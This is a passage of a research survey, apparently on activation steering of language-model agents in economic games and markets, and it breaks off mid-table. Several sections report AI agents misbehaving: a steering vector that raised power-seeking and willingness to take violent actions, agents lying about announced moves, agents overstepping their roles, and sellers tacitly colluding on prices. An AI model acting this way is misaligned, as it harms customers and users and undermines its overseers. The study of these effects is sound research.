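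The Ultimatum Game has a similar problem. Fan and colleagues count accepting a low offer as altruism, but a purely selfish agent would also accept, since 10 tokens are better than none. An experimenter who wants generous agents should therefore not calibrate the vector on this game.

The unsteered switching point was about 125 in the main experiment and about 100 on the self-hosted copy, where the agents also answered in free text instead of picking from a menu. That difference is half as large as the effect of moderate steering, so steering strengths calibrated in one setup may be wrong in another, even with the same model. In a population experiment, it seems best to define each type of agent by what it does in the final setup (e.g. "switches at 75") and to report α only as the setting used to produce that behavior.

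### Which traits steering can produce

Risk attitude may be an unusually easy case. Bas and Novak built vectors for 50 behaviors, using the same kind of contrasting instructions as the persona vectors, and applied them at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behavior. They compared the vectors with a plain instruction to the same model.

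| Category | Example | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviors | sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Style rules, the remaining category, gave mixed results. Steering could produce double spacing, for example, but was often worse than an instruction at producing capital letters.

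Bas and Novak conclude that steering changes a model's tendencies but cannot supply knowledge. A vector can make an answer more anxious or more flattering throughout. To write as Marie Curie, though, the model has to bring up particular facts at particular moments, and adding the same vector throughout doesn't select them. The choice of layer may also contribute to the failure. A name in the prompt passes through all 32 layers, while a vector added at layer 15 enters about halfway, perhaps after the layers that would have retrieved the facts. Bas and Novak acknowledge that other layers might work better for the behaviors that steering failed to produce.

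This mostly suits experiments with controlled populations, because the traits they usually vary, such as generosity, caution and suspicion, are tendencies. Prompts are probably better for assigning roles such as doctor or lawyer.

Steered answers were much less relevant and coherent than prompted ones, which the trait scores don't measure. Averaged over all trials, steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompting. A well-chosen steering strength might reduce quality less than these averages suggest. But the near tie between steering and prompting on personality traits is misleading if the steered agent has lost track of the question, since in a game it would also lose track of the rules.

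Bas and Novak varied the steering strength from 1 to 20. As it increased, relevance and coherence fell steadily toward zero, while the trait score rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength and then fell.

A calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the steering vector has length 2, at a right angle to it. With α = 1, the sum has length 10.2, and nearly all of it still encodes the text. With α = 20, the scaled steering vector has length 40 and the sum about 41. Llama models rescale activations to a standard size before processing them further, so the part that encodes the text shrinks to about a quarter of its former size. The later layers then receive almost the same input whatever the question was. The output becomes incoherent, so a judge finds little of the trait in it.

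Because trait expression follows an inverted U as α increases, an experimenter who tests only α = 0 and α = 10 and finds no difference may have missed a peak at 4. Two strengths on either side of the peak can also give agents the same trait score but very different competence. The position of the peak differs between traits, so setting α to 5 for both caution and generosity does not make the two manipulations equally strong.

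The ranking of the categories is also less settled than it appears in the table. When Bas and Novak varied the strength, persona archetypes and style rules peaked highest, while personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner. But in the comparison with prompting, personality traits did far better than archetypes. The order evidently depends on the strengths and questions included.

Across the 50 behaviors, Bas and Novak found that how clearly a vector separated the positive examples from the negative ones did not predict how well it steered (r = −0.045). With 50 data points, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.25, so the result excludes a strong link but not a weak one. They also describe the separation once as a gap between activations and once as a gap between trait scores, so it is somewhat unclear which gap they tested.

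The finding is still plausible. A direction separates examples well if the model's activations differ along it for any reason, including the length of the examples, but it steers well only if later layers use it to determine which words the model produces.

Computing the steering vector from more examples helped. For the "vegan" persona, vectors from few examples worked best at low strengths, while vectors from more examples kept improving at higher strengths. Bas and Novak suggest that about 10 examples are enough to find the direction, and that 100 or more reduce its noise, so the experimenter can use higher strengths before the text breaks down.

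### Isolating one variable

Even a well-calibrated vector can change more than one trait. In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) tried to remove the overlap between variables with linear algebra. Agents running on Llama-3.1-8B played a Dictator Game in which both players started with $20 and the agent decided how much to transfer. The prompt gave each agent a gender and an age, told it whether it would meet the recipient afterward, and framed the game as one where it could only give money or one where it could give or take. Ma randomized all four variables in each of 1,000 trials.

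The gender vector is the average activation over trials with a female agent minus the average over trials with a male one. The other variables vary randomly, so their effects roughly cancel, which makes the contrast cleaner than one between hand-written prefixes.

The resulting vectors can still overlap. If the model associates women with giving, for example, the gender vector will point partly along the framing vector. Ma removed such overlaps by orthogonalization, which subtracts from one vector the part that lies along another:

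v_g|f = v_g − [(v_g · v_f) / |v_f|²] v_f

Here v_g is the gender vector, v_f is the framing vector, and v_g|f is what remains of the gender vector after the subtraction. The dot product v_g · v_f multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. It is zero when the vectors are orthogonal (at right angles). Ma repeated the subtraction for the other variables.

Ma also computed a decision vector v_d, the average activation when the agent gave $10 minus the average when it gave nothing. The last step was to project the remaining gender vector onto it:

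p = [(v_g|f · v_d) / |v_d|²] v_d

The steered activation is h + αp. Ma added p instead of the full gender vector v_g|f because the rest of that vector might change the agent's style or reasoning without affecting the gift.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the vectors for framing, gender and the decision are v_f = (2, 0), v_g = (1, 1) and v_d = (2, 1). The dot product of v_g and v_f is 2 and |v_f|² is 4, so we subtract half of v_f from v_g. This leaves v_g|f = (0, 1), which is orthogonal to v_f. Its dot product with v_d is 1 and |v_d|² is 5, so its projection onto v_d is p = 0.2 × (2, 1) = (0.4, 0.2).

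The example also shows a flaw in the procedure. The vector (0, 1) had no framing in it, but its projection, (0.4, 0.2), is mostly framing, so the projection brings back what the subtraction removed. The projection p is always a multiple of the decision vector, so starting from age instead of gender would change only its length or sign. The vector Ma injected as gender therefore pushes toward or away from giving, and the gender vector determines only the size and sign of that push.

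Ma tested 61 steering strengths from −30 to 30 at each of 31 layers, running 1,000 trials in each of the 1,891 settings, and measured the gap between female and male agents in how often they gave anything. Without steering, female agents' odds of giving were 1.24 times male agents' odds, which was not a statistically significant difference. With steering, the gap was significant in 320 settings, and female agents gave more often in 315 of them. But the gap was almost unrelated to steering strength (absolute correlation below 0.05), and it stayed positive when the strength was negative.

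Ma takes the 320 settings as evidence that the manipulation can work, and attributes the lack of a relationship with strength to complex interactions inside the model. A simpler reading is that steering did not change the gap between female and male agents' gifts. The unsteered gap was 0.211 in log-odds, with a standard error of about 0.19. If the true gap was that size and steering never affected it, the gap would be significant by chance in about a fifth of the settings, or nearly 400, and almost always in the positive direction. This is close to what Ma found. An unchanged gap is also plausible because female and male agents received the same push, and a push toward giving should raise everyone's gifts and leave the gap about the same.

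Ma's framing vector pointed in almost the same direction as the decision vector. Framing also had the largest effect on behavior: the odds of a gift were 2.9 times as high when the agent could only give. Gender had almost no component along the decision vector after Ma removed its overlap with the other variables. This may be partly an artifact, because Ma could randomize the frame but not the decision. Trials that ended in a gift contained more "give" frames, so the decision vector contains some framing. Removing framing from the gender vector therefore also removes much of what it could have shared with the decision vector.

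Even if an experimenter avoids these problems and adds v_g|f itself, orthogonality guarantees only that its dot product with the listed vectors is zero at the layer of the intervention. Later layers mix directions, so a vector with no framing component at layer 15 can still affect how the model treats the frame at layer 25. The procedure also does nothing about traits that the experimenter did not list.

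Steering can also change unlisted traits in surprising ways. One vector for Qwen3.6-27B came from contrasting prompts that said a script would check the answer with prompts that said a person would evaluate it. Steering toward the script made the model more willing to take violent actions in safety tests. The prompts differed in both who judged the answer and what was judged, since a script checks for correctness while a person rates overall quality. An informal follow-up removed the correctness part with the same kind of subtraction that Ma used. The remaining vector still roughly doubled the model's power-seeking score, while a random vector raised it only slightly.

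None of those prompts mentions power. An experimenter who used the vector to study how agents behave under automated review could have created power-seeking agents without knowing it, and the vector would have passed any check of whether the agents expected a script to grade them. A purer vector might not help. If the model learned in training to associate scripts with ruthless behavior, even a perfect vector for "a script will grade this" would also make the agents more ruthless.

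Experimenters cannot establish by algebra that a treatment changes only the intended disposition, so they have to test for it. A reasonable minimum is to measure several traits that should not change, to do this at every strength used, and to repeat the measurements with a random vector of the same length as the steering vector.

### Setting several traits at once

Some population experiments need agents with more than one disposition, such as generous agents that are also cautious. Experimenters can combine a vector for each trait, but overlap between the vectors makes this less effective. Suppose two trait vectors have length one and a dot product of 0.6. Adding the first and subtracting the second, to raise one trait and lower the other, moves the activation by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 along the first and by −0.4 along the second, less than half the intended shift. To get the full effect, the experimenter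 would have to multiply both vectors by 2.5, which risks going past the peak of the inverted U.

Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, identify another problem when vectors are added at different layers. Each probe learns a trait's direction from the activations of an unsteered model. Once a vector is added at an earlier layer, later layers receive activations unlike any in the probe's training data, so the direction learned for a second trait may no longer correspond to that trait.

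Their solution, Sequential Adaptive Steering, trains the probes one after another for the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). The first probe is an ordinary one. For the second, the researchers steer the model with the first vector at random strengths, record the shifted activations, and train on these together with unshifted ones. For the third, they use activations shifted by both earlier vectors, and so on.

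The random strengths separate the traits because they are unrelated to whether an example shows the second trait. An activation's position along the first vector therefore becomes an unreliable predictor of the second trait, and the second probe learns to give it less weight. The extraversion and openness vectors overlapped considerably when trained independently, but the overlaps among all five vectors were much smaller after sequential training.

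For each trait, Hoppe and colleagues chose the layer with the highest Fisher ratio:

FR = (μ₊ − μ₋)² / (σ₊² + σ₋²)

This is the squared distance between the average projections of the high and low examples, divided by the sum of the variances within the two groups.

The method was tested on Llama-3-8B, with the goal of raising extraversion and neuroticism while lowering agreeableness. GPT-4 scored each trait from 1 to 5. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is to a language model, rises sharply when the text becomes incoherent.

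| | Extraversion (goal: up) | Neuroticism (goal: up) | Agreeableness (goal: down) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Independently trained vectors | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Sequential training | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

The independently trained vectors barely moved the traits and nearly tripled the perplexity. Sequential training moved all three traits by 0.7 to 1.4 points. Scores on two standard tests of truthfulness and common sense did not change. Perplexity still rose by 46 percent, just under Hoppe and colleagues' limit of 50 percent, so these agents were close to the maximum usable strength.

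The choice of layer mattered as much as the training, since the traits hardly changed at random layers. Although the Fisher ratio measures separation, this result need not conflict with Bas and Novak's finding, because they compared different behaviors at one layer, while the Fisher ratio compares different layers for one trait. Separation may well help researchers choose where to steer even if it can't predict which traits will respond.

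All of these trait scores come from a questionnaire. The steered model wrote a short sentence about itself in response to each of 44 statements, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and GPT-4 rated how strongly the sentence agreed with the statement. The scores therefore measure how the model describes itself, although Hoppe and colleagues regard them as a measure of behavior. An experimenter would have to repeat the comparison using the model's decisions before using the method in a population.

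Separating the traits also changes what they mean. If extraverted text tends to be more open to new ideas, a probe trained to ignore the extraversion direction captures only the part of openness that is unrelated to extraversion. Later probes lose more, because each is trained to ignore the directions of all the earlier ones. Training openness before extraversion would probably change both vectors, so the description of the treatment should include the order.

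Hoppe and colleagues note that the maximum safe strength of each trait falls as more traits are active. An experimenter who compares agents steered on one trait with agents steered on three would therefore also be comparing different strengths, unless all the agents stay within the limit for three traits.

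## Steered pairs in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In the experiments so far, a steered agent made single decisions and no other agent responded to them. Ong and colleagues had steered agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, first against simple programs and then against other steered agents. Their inspiration was the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which computer programs played the repeated game against one another. Each round had these payoffs, in years of prison:

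| A's move | B's move | A serves | B serves | Total | A's years minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| cooperate | defect | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| defect | cooperate | 0 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| defect | defect | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

In a single round, defecting always shortens a player's own sentence, but over repeated rounds it can lengthen the total. Suppose B starts by cooperating and then copies A's previous move. Over ten rounds, A serves 10 years if it always cooperates and 27 if it always defects (none in the first round and three in each of the other nine). A selfish agent that plans ahead may therefore cooperate, so cooperation in the repeated game is weaker evidence of kindness than a gift in the Dictator Game.

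### Steering five traits

The agents ran on Mistral-Nemo, a model with 12 billion parameters. For each Big Five trait, Ong and colleagues took neutral openings of texts and put a statement before each one that the model's personality was either 100 percent or 0 percent that trait. They recorded the difference in activations between the two versions of each opening. As the steering vector, they used the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most, whereas Sun and Zhang averaged the differences. They added this vector at 16 middle layers for every token, with a strength of 3.5 or −3.5.

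Ong and colleagues used a steering strength of 3.5 for all five traits, chosen to maximize the effect. Bas and Novak found that the best strength differs between traits, so a weak result for extraversion may only mean that 3.5 was the wrong strength for it. Ong and colleagues also had no manipulation check apart from the games. They observe that the agents' behavior fits the common understanding of the traits, but using that behavior as evidence that the steering worked is circular, and a separate check is supposed to prevent this.

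The five vectors serve as rough controls for one another. If steering of this size in any direction made the model cooperate, all five should have had similar effects, but agreeableness stood out on most measures.

### Opponents that follow a fixed rule

In the first setup, the opponent was a program that always cooperated, always defected, or chose at random, with a probability of defecting of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Ong and colleagues defined four rates and report the medians:

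| Rate | How often the agent... | Opponent | Unsteered | Agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troublemaking | defects after the opponent cooperated | always cooperates | above 0 | 0.00 |
| Exploitability | cooperates although the opponent defects | always defects | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Forgiveness | cooperates once the opponent has gone back from defecting to cooperating | random | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Retaliation | defects in response to a defection | random | 1.00 | 0.25 |

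Steering toward conscientiousness or openness also lowered troublemaking to zero, but agreeableness had the largest effect on the other three rates.

The names of the last two rates suggest an agent that reacts to its opponent, but the numbers hardly show one. A retaliation rate of 0.25 means that the agreeable agent cooperated about 75 percent of the time after a defection. Its forgiveness rate means that it also cooperated about 75 percent of the time after the opponent had returned to cooperation. The unsteered agent defected in both situations. So against the random opponent, steering mostly raised the overall level of cooperation, and the opponent's last move made little difference either way. (This is a rough reading, since each number is a median over many games.)

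The agreeable agent adjusted to its opponent. It cooperated nearly always with the program that always cooperated, about three quarters of the time with the random one, and less than half the time with the one that always defected. To separate forgiveness from a general tendency to cooperate, an experimenter could subtract the agent's rate of cooperation after the opponent defects from its rate after the opponent cooperates. An agent that ignores the opponent's moves would score zero, however often it cooperates.

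None of these opponents reacted to what the agent did, so always defecting was the best strategy against all of them. Each time the agent cooperates with the constant defector, it gets two extra years in prison. At a cooperation rate of 0.44, that adds up to almost nine years over ten rounds. The setup can measure how much the agreeable agent loses by cooperating, but it gives the agent no way to gain. Playing against an opponent that copies the agent's last move would have tested whether agreeable agents can also reach the 10-year outcome that selfish planners should want.

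Agreeableness seems to have a similar effect in other models. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), Sakai and colleagues gave three OpenAI models Big Five personalities in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and agreeableness led to cooperation in all three. The human evidence is more mixed. One study the paper cites found that agreeable people cooperate more in a repeated game. Another found that personality predicted people's choices only when they played for real money, and that the traits that mattered were low neuroticism and high openness. AI agents always play for hypothetical prison sentences, so a close match with people's behavior under real stakes is hard to interpret.

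### Announcing a move

The second setup added one-word messages. Before each round, the opponent announced a randomly chosen move, and the agent then announced its own before playing. The opponent could still change its move after hearing the agent's announcement. Ong and colleagues measured the lying rate, which is how often the agent's move differed from the one it announced.

Under their rules for switching moves, the programmed "altruistic" opponent always ends up making the move that the agent announced, and the "selfish" one always defects, whatever the agent announced. Against the altruistic opponent, an agent that announces cooperation and then defects goes free in every round, so lying is the best selfish strategy.

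The unsteered agent had a median lying rate of 0.70. With agreeableness steering, the rate fell to 0.00 against the altruistic opponent and 0.10 against the selfish one. With conscientiousness steering, it fell to 0.10 and 0.20, respectively. Ong and colleagues conclude that these traits promote honesty whatever the opponent does.

A simpler explanation is that the steered agents cooperated more. An agent that always announces cooperation and always cooperates has a lying rate of zero, even if it has no regard for the truth. The unsteered agent seems to lie mostly by announcing cooperation and then defecting, a bluff it plans in a sample response. An agent that stops defecting has no use for this bluff. To test honesty separately, an experimenter could look only at rounds in which the agent defects and measure how often it had announced defection.

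The sample responses also contain mistakes about the game. A conscientious agent argues that always cooperating is best in the long run even if the other player consistently defects, although this means serving 50 years over ten rounds instead of the 30 it would serve by defecting. The unsteered agent makes mistakes too, such as expecting to serve one year if its bluff succeeds, when it would go free. A handful of samples can't show whether steering made the reasoning worse. An experimenter could test this by asking steered and unsteered agents how many years each outcome brings.

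### The grid of steered pairs

In the third setup, both players were steered agents, which makes it the smallest possible population experiment. Steering five traits in two directions gives ten kinds of agent, and pairing every kind with every kind gives 100 ordered pairs. The order matters because B hears A's announcement before choosing its final move, while A finds out only after the round whether B did what it had announced.

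Two agreeable agents together served 60 percent fewer years than the unsteered pair, which is close to the largest reduction the payoffs allow. A pair serves between two and six years per round. Since the agreeable pair served at least two years per round, and this was 40 percent of the unsteered pair's total, the unsteered pair must have served at least five. The unsteered pair served at most six, so the agreeable pair served at most 2.4. The unsteered agents were therefore close to constant mutual defection, and the agreeable agents must have both cooperated in at least 87 percent of rounds.

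Ong and colleagues also report that agreeable and conscientious agents consistently did worst on their own years. This is consistent with the first result because the personal score is an agent's years minus its partner's. In the payoff table, that difference is always 0 or 5 for a player who cooperates and 0 or −5 for one who defects. An agent that cooperates more than its partner must therefore score worse than its partner, however short its sentence is.

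Suppose that agreeable agents always cooperate and unsteered ones always defect. Two agreeable agents then serve one year each per round, while two unsteered agents serve three each. An agreeable agent does badly only in a mixed pair, where it serves five years and its partner serves none. "Worst individually" therefore means worse than the partner.

The real agents are less extreme. At the cooperation rate of 0.44 from the first setup, an agreeable agent facing a constant defector serves an average of 3.88 years per round, and the defector serves 1.68. Their total is 5.56 years, compared with six under mutual defection. Making one agent agreeable therefore shortens the pair's total sentence only slightly and lengthens that agent's own. Most of the benefit comes from making the second agent agreeable too.

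This is a problem if different people choose the agents. *CoopEval* (2026) treats a grid of pairings between language models as a game in which each player picks a model to play on its behalf. The same can be done with dispositions. In the simplified case above, if the opponent sends an agreeable agent, an owner gets zero years by sending an unsteered agent and one year by sending an agreeable one. If the opponent sends an unsteered agent, the owner gets three years by sending an unsteered agent and five by sending an agreeable one. Each owner is better off with the unsteered agent in both cases, so choosing a disposition is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, raise a similar concern that competition may push deployed systems toward aggressive behavior.

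### Does steering one agent change the other?

The grid records how long the agents served, which depends on both players' moves. An experimenter may also want to know whether steering one agent changes how the other behaves. The usual design has four conditions: neither agent steered (UU), only the first (SU), only the second (US), and both (SS). For any outcome Y, the extra effect of steering both is

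c = (Y_SS − Y_US) − (Y_SU − Y_UU)

If c is zero, steering the first agent has the same effect whether or not the second is steered. The value of c can differ between behavior and outcomes. If each agent always cooperates when steered and always defects otherwise, neither affects the other's moves, and c is zero for the number of cooperators. For total years in prison, c is (2 − 5) − (5 − 6) = −2, because the payoffs reward joint cooperation. An experimenter who sees only the years could wrongly conclude that the agents influence each other's moves.

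Chebrolu, Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, used these four conditions in simulated haggling over second-hand goods. Llama-3.1-8B played the buyer and Mistral-7B the seller, and the steering vector came from examples of counter-offers. They concluded that the changes in behavior stayed with the steered agent and did not compound.

The experiment supports a narrower claim. Some notes to the results describe SS as two steered agents, but according to the method description, only the buyer was steered, and the two letters stand for its first and second replies. The study also measured only the buyer, though the seller may well have changed its behavior, since it had instructions to respond to the buyer's tone and to stay firm with rude buyers.

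| Share of buyers showing... | UU | SU | US | SS | SS if the effects simply added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gratitude | 18% | 39% | 44% | 51% | 65% |
| apologies | 10% | 19% | 28% | 36% | 37% |
| indirect requests | 12% | 26% | 39% | 45% | 53% |
| directness | 47% | 35% | 26% | 21% | 14% |

Chebrolu and colleagues base their conclusion on comparing US with SS, where no difference was statistically significant. But all six features they measured, including the four above, moved further in the steered direction in SS. The combined effect almost exactly equals the sum of the two separate effects for apologies, and is 14 points smaller than the sum for gratitude. The data therefore give no sign that steering at one turn amplifies steering at the next, but they don't show that the extra steering had no effect.

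Chebrolu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out a ceiling effect. If only half of the conversations contain anything to thank the seller for, and steering the second reply already brings gratitude to 44 percent, any further influence can add at most six points. The result would look the same as if the two influences were unrelated. To avoid this, they suggest weaker initial steering. If it raised gratitude only from 18 to 25 percent, there would be room to detect a further influence.

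In these longer negotiations, steering changed the buyer's manners but had no significant effect on prices or on how often the two sides agreed. Agreements were rare (apparently around 5 to 7 percent of 515 conversations), so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on either.

### From pairs to groups

In working teams, each member can have its own vector. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, studied teams of agents that develop software, in which a code reviewer, for example, may start rewriting the code instead of commenting on it. For each role, they computed the average change in activations when the role's instructions were added to a task. They also trained a linear probe to estimate the probability p that the agent was overstepping its role, and steered with

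h′ = h + αpv

so that the push is strong only when the agent seems to be straying. In one team running on Qwen2.5-7B, the share of tasks with any overstepping fell from 42.7 to 7.8 percent, and the quality score of the software rose from 0.755 to 0.838.

Constant steering reduced overstepping further, to 5.9 percent, but quality was lower (0.821) and the agents occasionally produced meaningless text. An experimenter who looked only at the manipulation check would have picked this worse setting. Yang and colleagues steered the whole team at once, so their results don't show how much any one member's vector contributed.

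Steering a minority of agents can change the outcome for the whole group. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment with the game Among Us, in which two impostors try to deceive the other players, the crewmates. Steering only the impostors toward honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from about 49 percent to 95 percent with one steering method and 80 percent with another. Neither method measurably reduced the model's capabilities, so the impostors more likely lost because they were honest than because they played badly. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, steering hurt the steered agents and helped the others.

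Results from pairs can predict what a larger group does if its members meet two at a time and treat each partner as they would in an isolated pair. Let t₂, t₁ and t₀ be the total years served by pairs with two, one and no agreeable agents. In a group of N agents with k agreeable ones, the average total over all possible pairs is

T(k) = [k(k − 1)t₂ + 2k(N − k)t₁ + (N − k)(N − k − 1)t₀] / [N(N − 1)]

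With ten agents and the simplified totals of 2, 5 and 6 years, T falls from 6 to 5.8 years when the first agent becomes agreeable, and from 2.6 to 2 years when the last one does. Most of the benefit comes from the later agents, even though no agent influences another.

The prediction fails if agents carry their experience with one partner over to the next, choose whom to play with, or start to cooperate only once several others do, or if dispositions spread between agents. In a shared fishery or a market, an agent can't reward one member and punish another by changing its own catch or price, so its response to a defector affects everyone. Experiments with pairs can't detect these effects, but they provide a predicted curve to compare with the results from a larger group. If T(k) in the group differs clearly from the prediction, the group has some effect that was absent in the pairs.

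## A price-setting market with one, two or three steered sellers

A seller that cuts its price takes customers from every rival, so a single seller with a chosen disposition might change what all customers pay. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer, Tosato and colleagues (2026) steered one, two or three sellers in a small simulated market and recorded prices and profits. They worry about tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high without any agreement, and want AI agents to pass a pricing test before companies may use them to set prices.

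### The pricing game

In the Bertrand game, all sellers choose their prices at the same time in each period, and each then serves every customer who wants to buy from it. A cheaper seller sells more, but it doesn't take the whole market, because the products differ somewhat. If seller i charges pᵢ dollars, it sells

qᵢ = 100 × exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [1 + Σⱼ exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25)]

units, where the sum runs over all the sellers. The 1 represents customers who buy nothing, and 0.25 sets how strongly customers react to price differences (a smaller number would make them react more). Each unit costs $1 to make, so the seller's profit is (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ.

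Two prices serve as benchmarks. At the competitive or Nash price, $1.473, neither of two sellers can earn more by changing only its own price. The monopoly price, $1.925, is what a single owner of both firms would charge.

| Prices of the two sellers | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| both $1.473 | 47.14 each | 22.30 each |
| both $1.925 | 36.49 each | 33.75 each |
| $1.65 and $1.925 | 63.3 and 21.1 | 41.2 and 19.5 |

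As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sellers do well if neither undercuts the other, but each can gain for a while by undercutting. Unlike that game, the market has many possible prices between the competitive and monopoly levels, and sellers who cannot talk have to find one that both will keep to.

Economists used this market to study pricing software before language models could take part in it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), simple learning algorithms came to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) replaced the algorithms with language models given plain instructions to maximize long-run profit, and prices rose much faster.

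The sellers in Riemer and colleagues' market ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes out its reasoning, often thousands of tokens, before it names a price. The prompt gave the unit cost, the highest price any customer would pay ($2.89) and a record of past prices and the seller's own sales and profits, but not the demand formula. The record began with an invented round with both prices within five cents of the competitive price, so the sellers had to reach any higher price on their own. Each market ran for 300 periods, and the researchers repeated every condition 20 times.

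### The profit-gain index

Riemer and colleagues measure collusion by how much of the possible extra profit the sellers obtain:

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π̄ is the average profit per seller, πᴺ the profit at the competitive price and πᴹ the profit at the monopoly price. The unsteered sellers earned 27.36 on average, so their index was

Δ = (27.36 − 22.30) / (33.75 − 22.30) = 0.44

They captured 44 percent of what a perfect cartel would have gained, although their instructions did not mention collusion.

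The index depends on profit, so it falls again once prices rise above the monopoly level and customers stop buying. It also falls when prices are erratic. The unsteered sellers charged $1.669 on average. If both had charged exactly that in every period, the demand formula would give an index of 0.63. The actual index was 0.44 because prices varied between sellers, periods or runs. A treatment can therefore raise the index by making prices steadier as well as by raising them.

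### A vector built from consequences

Sun and Zhang built their altruism vector from a description of altruism, whereas Riemer and colleagues started from what happened in the market. They ran ten markets with the default prompt. Then, from each of the 300 periods in each market, they ran ten continuations of ten periods each. The average profit gain over these continuations estimates how a decision affected later profit. They picked the 50 periods that most promoted collusion and the 50 that most promoted competition, leaving out the first two rounds, which always had an outsized effect.

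The researchers then computed the vector the same way as a persona vector, from the sellers' written reasoning in the selected periods, and scaled it to length one.

This takes far more computation than a trait vector. Ten continuations of ten periods from each of 3,000 starting points make 300,000 simulated periods, whereas Sun and Zhang needed 500 prompts. The experimenter must also rewind the market, which is impossible with human traders. Fish and colleagues reset a market for a different purpose. They replaced an agent's latest notes with notes about avoiding price wars and found that the agent then set substantially higher prices.

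In their main text, Riemer and colleagues describe selecting the periods with the largest changes in expected profit gain, but in their appendix they describe selecting those with the highest and lowest levels. If one decision raises the expected gain from 0.1 to 0.3 while the gain in another market stays at 0.8, the first market has the larger change and the second has the higher level. A vector made from changes should capture reasoning that pushes prices up, while one made from levels may mostly capture what a seller writes when prices are already high, including the larger numbers it quotes.

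The contrast is also less controlled than in the matched pairs of Panickssery and colleagues. The collusive and competitive periods come from different points in different markets, so any systematic difference in their histories ends up in the vector.

Still, building a vector from behavior avoids the problem that Sun and Zhang had with forgiveness. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) compared a vector built from behavior with one built from contrasting words for risk and safety. For the first, they had a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model make 3,000 choices between gambles, estimated from these how attractive it found each gamble, and looked for the direction in its activations that best predicted the estimates. Steering along this direction clearly increased or decreased the model's risk-taking, while the word-based vector had little effect.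 A word list is a weak baseline, though, since it involves no decisions or full sentences. *RoboIRS* (2026) applies the approach outside language, by contrasting a robot controller's activations in successful and failed attempts at a task.

The drawback of selecting a vector for its link to the outcome, as Riemer and colleagues do, is that nobody knows what disposition it produces. Sellers might earn more together because they are more patient, more willing to match a rival's price, or simply better at finding a profitable one. The experimenter has to work out which, whereas an altruism vector's intended disposition is named in advance and the experimenter tests whether it changes the outcome.

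The last possibility deserves attention because the unsteered model is not very good at pricing. Riemer and colleagues found that, with a market to itself, it earned about 72 percent of the highest possible profit when told to maximize profit and about 88 percent when told to maximize demand instead. Steering a seller with no rivals would be a useful manipulation check. If the vector raised that seller's profit too, at least part of the effect would be pricing skill rather than collusion.

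### Steering both sellers

The researchers tried the vector at several of the model's 28 layers. It worked best at layer 18, about two thirds of the way through, and had no consistent effect at layer 26. These are the results at layer 18 with both sellers steered, with 95 percent confidence intervals over the 20 runs:

| Steering strength | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | $1.494 ± 0.013 | 0.013 ± 0.042 |
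| −35 | $1.506 ± 0.025 | 0.045 ± 0.073 |
| −15 | $1.529 ± 0.051 | 0.162 ± 0.154 |
| 0 | $1.669 ± 0.070 | 0.442 ± 0.136 |
| 15 | $1.675 ± 0.121 | 0.400 ± 0.221 |
| 35 | $1.738 ± 0.083 | 0.625 ± 0.111 |
| 50 | $1.766 ± 0.026 | 0.781 ± 0.044 |

(The inner strengths are ±15 in this table of results but ±10 in another. The correlation that Riemer and colleagues report fits ±10.)

At a strength of −50 the sellers charged two cents more than the competitive price, and at 50 they reached the highest profit gain in any of the experiments. Steering worked in both directions, unlike with Sun and Zhang's altruism vector. The study has no random control vector, but if steering merely disturbed the model, it would be unlikely to lower prices with one sign and raise them with the other.

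The runs also became more alike. The confidence interval for profit gain is about a third as wide at −50 and at 50 as it is without steering. Roughly a third of the rise in profit seems to come from sellers that varied their prices less or matched each other better. If prices had been constant, moving from $1.669 to $1.766 would have raised the index from 0.63 to 0.85, an increase of 0.22, but the actual increase was 0.34.

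The result at −50 could also mean that the vector makes sellers reluctant to change their prices, not more competitive. Every market starts near the competitive price, so either effect would keep prices there. Starting some markets near the monopoly price would distinguish the two, since competitive sellers should lower the price and reluctant ones should leave it where it is.

Language models that read the sellers' reasoning did not detect the change in pricing, so a manipulation check based on the sellers' words would have missed it here too.

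### Prompts that raised prices and lowered profit

Riemer and colleagues also tried to influence the sellers with instructions.

| Treatment | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | $1.669 | 0.442 |
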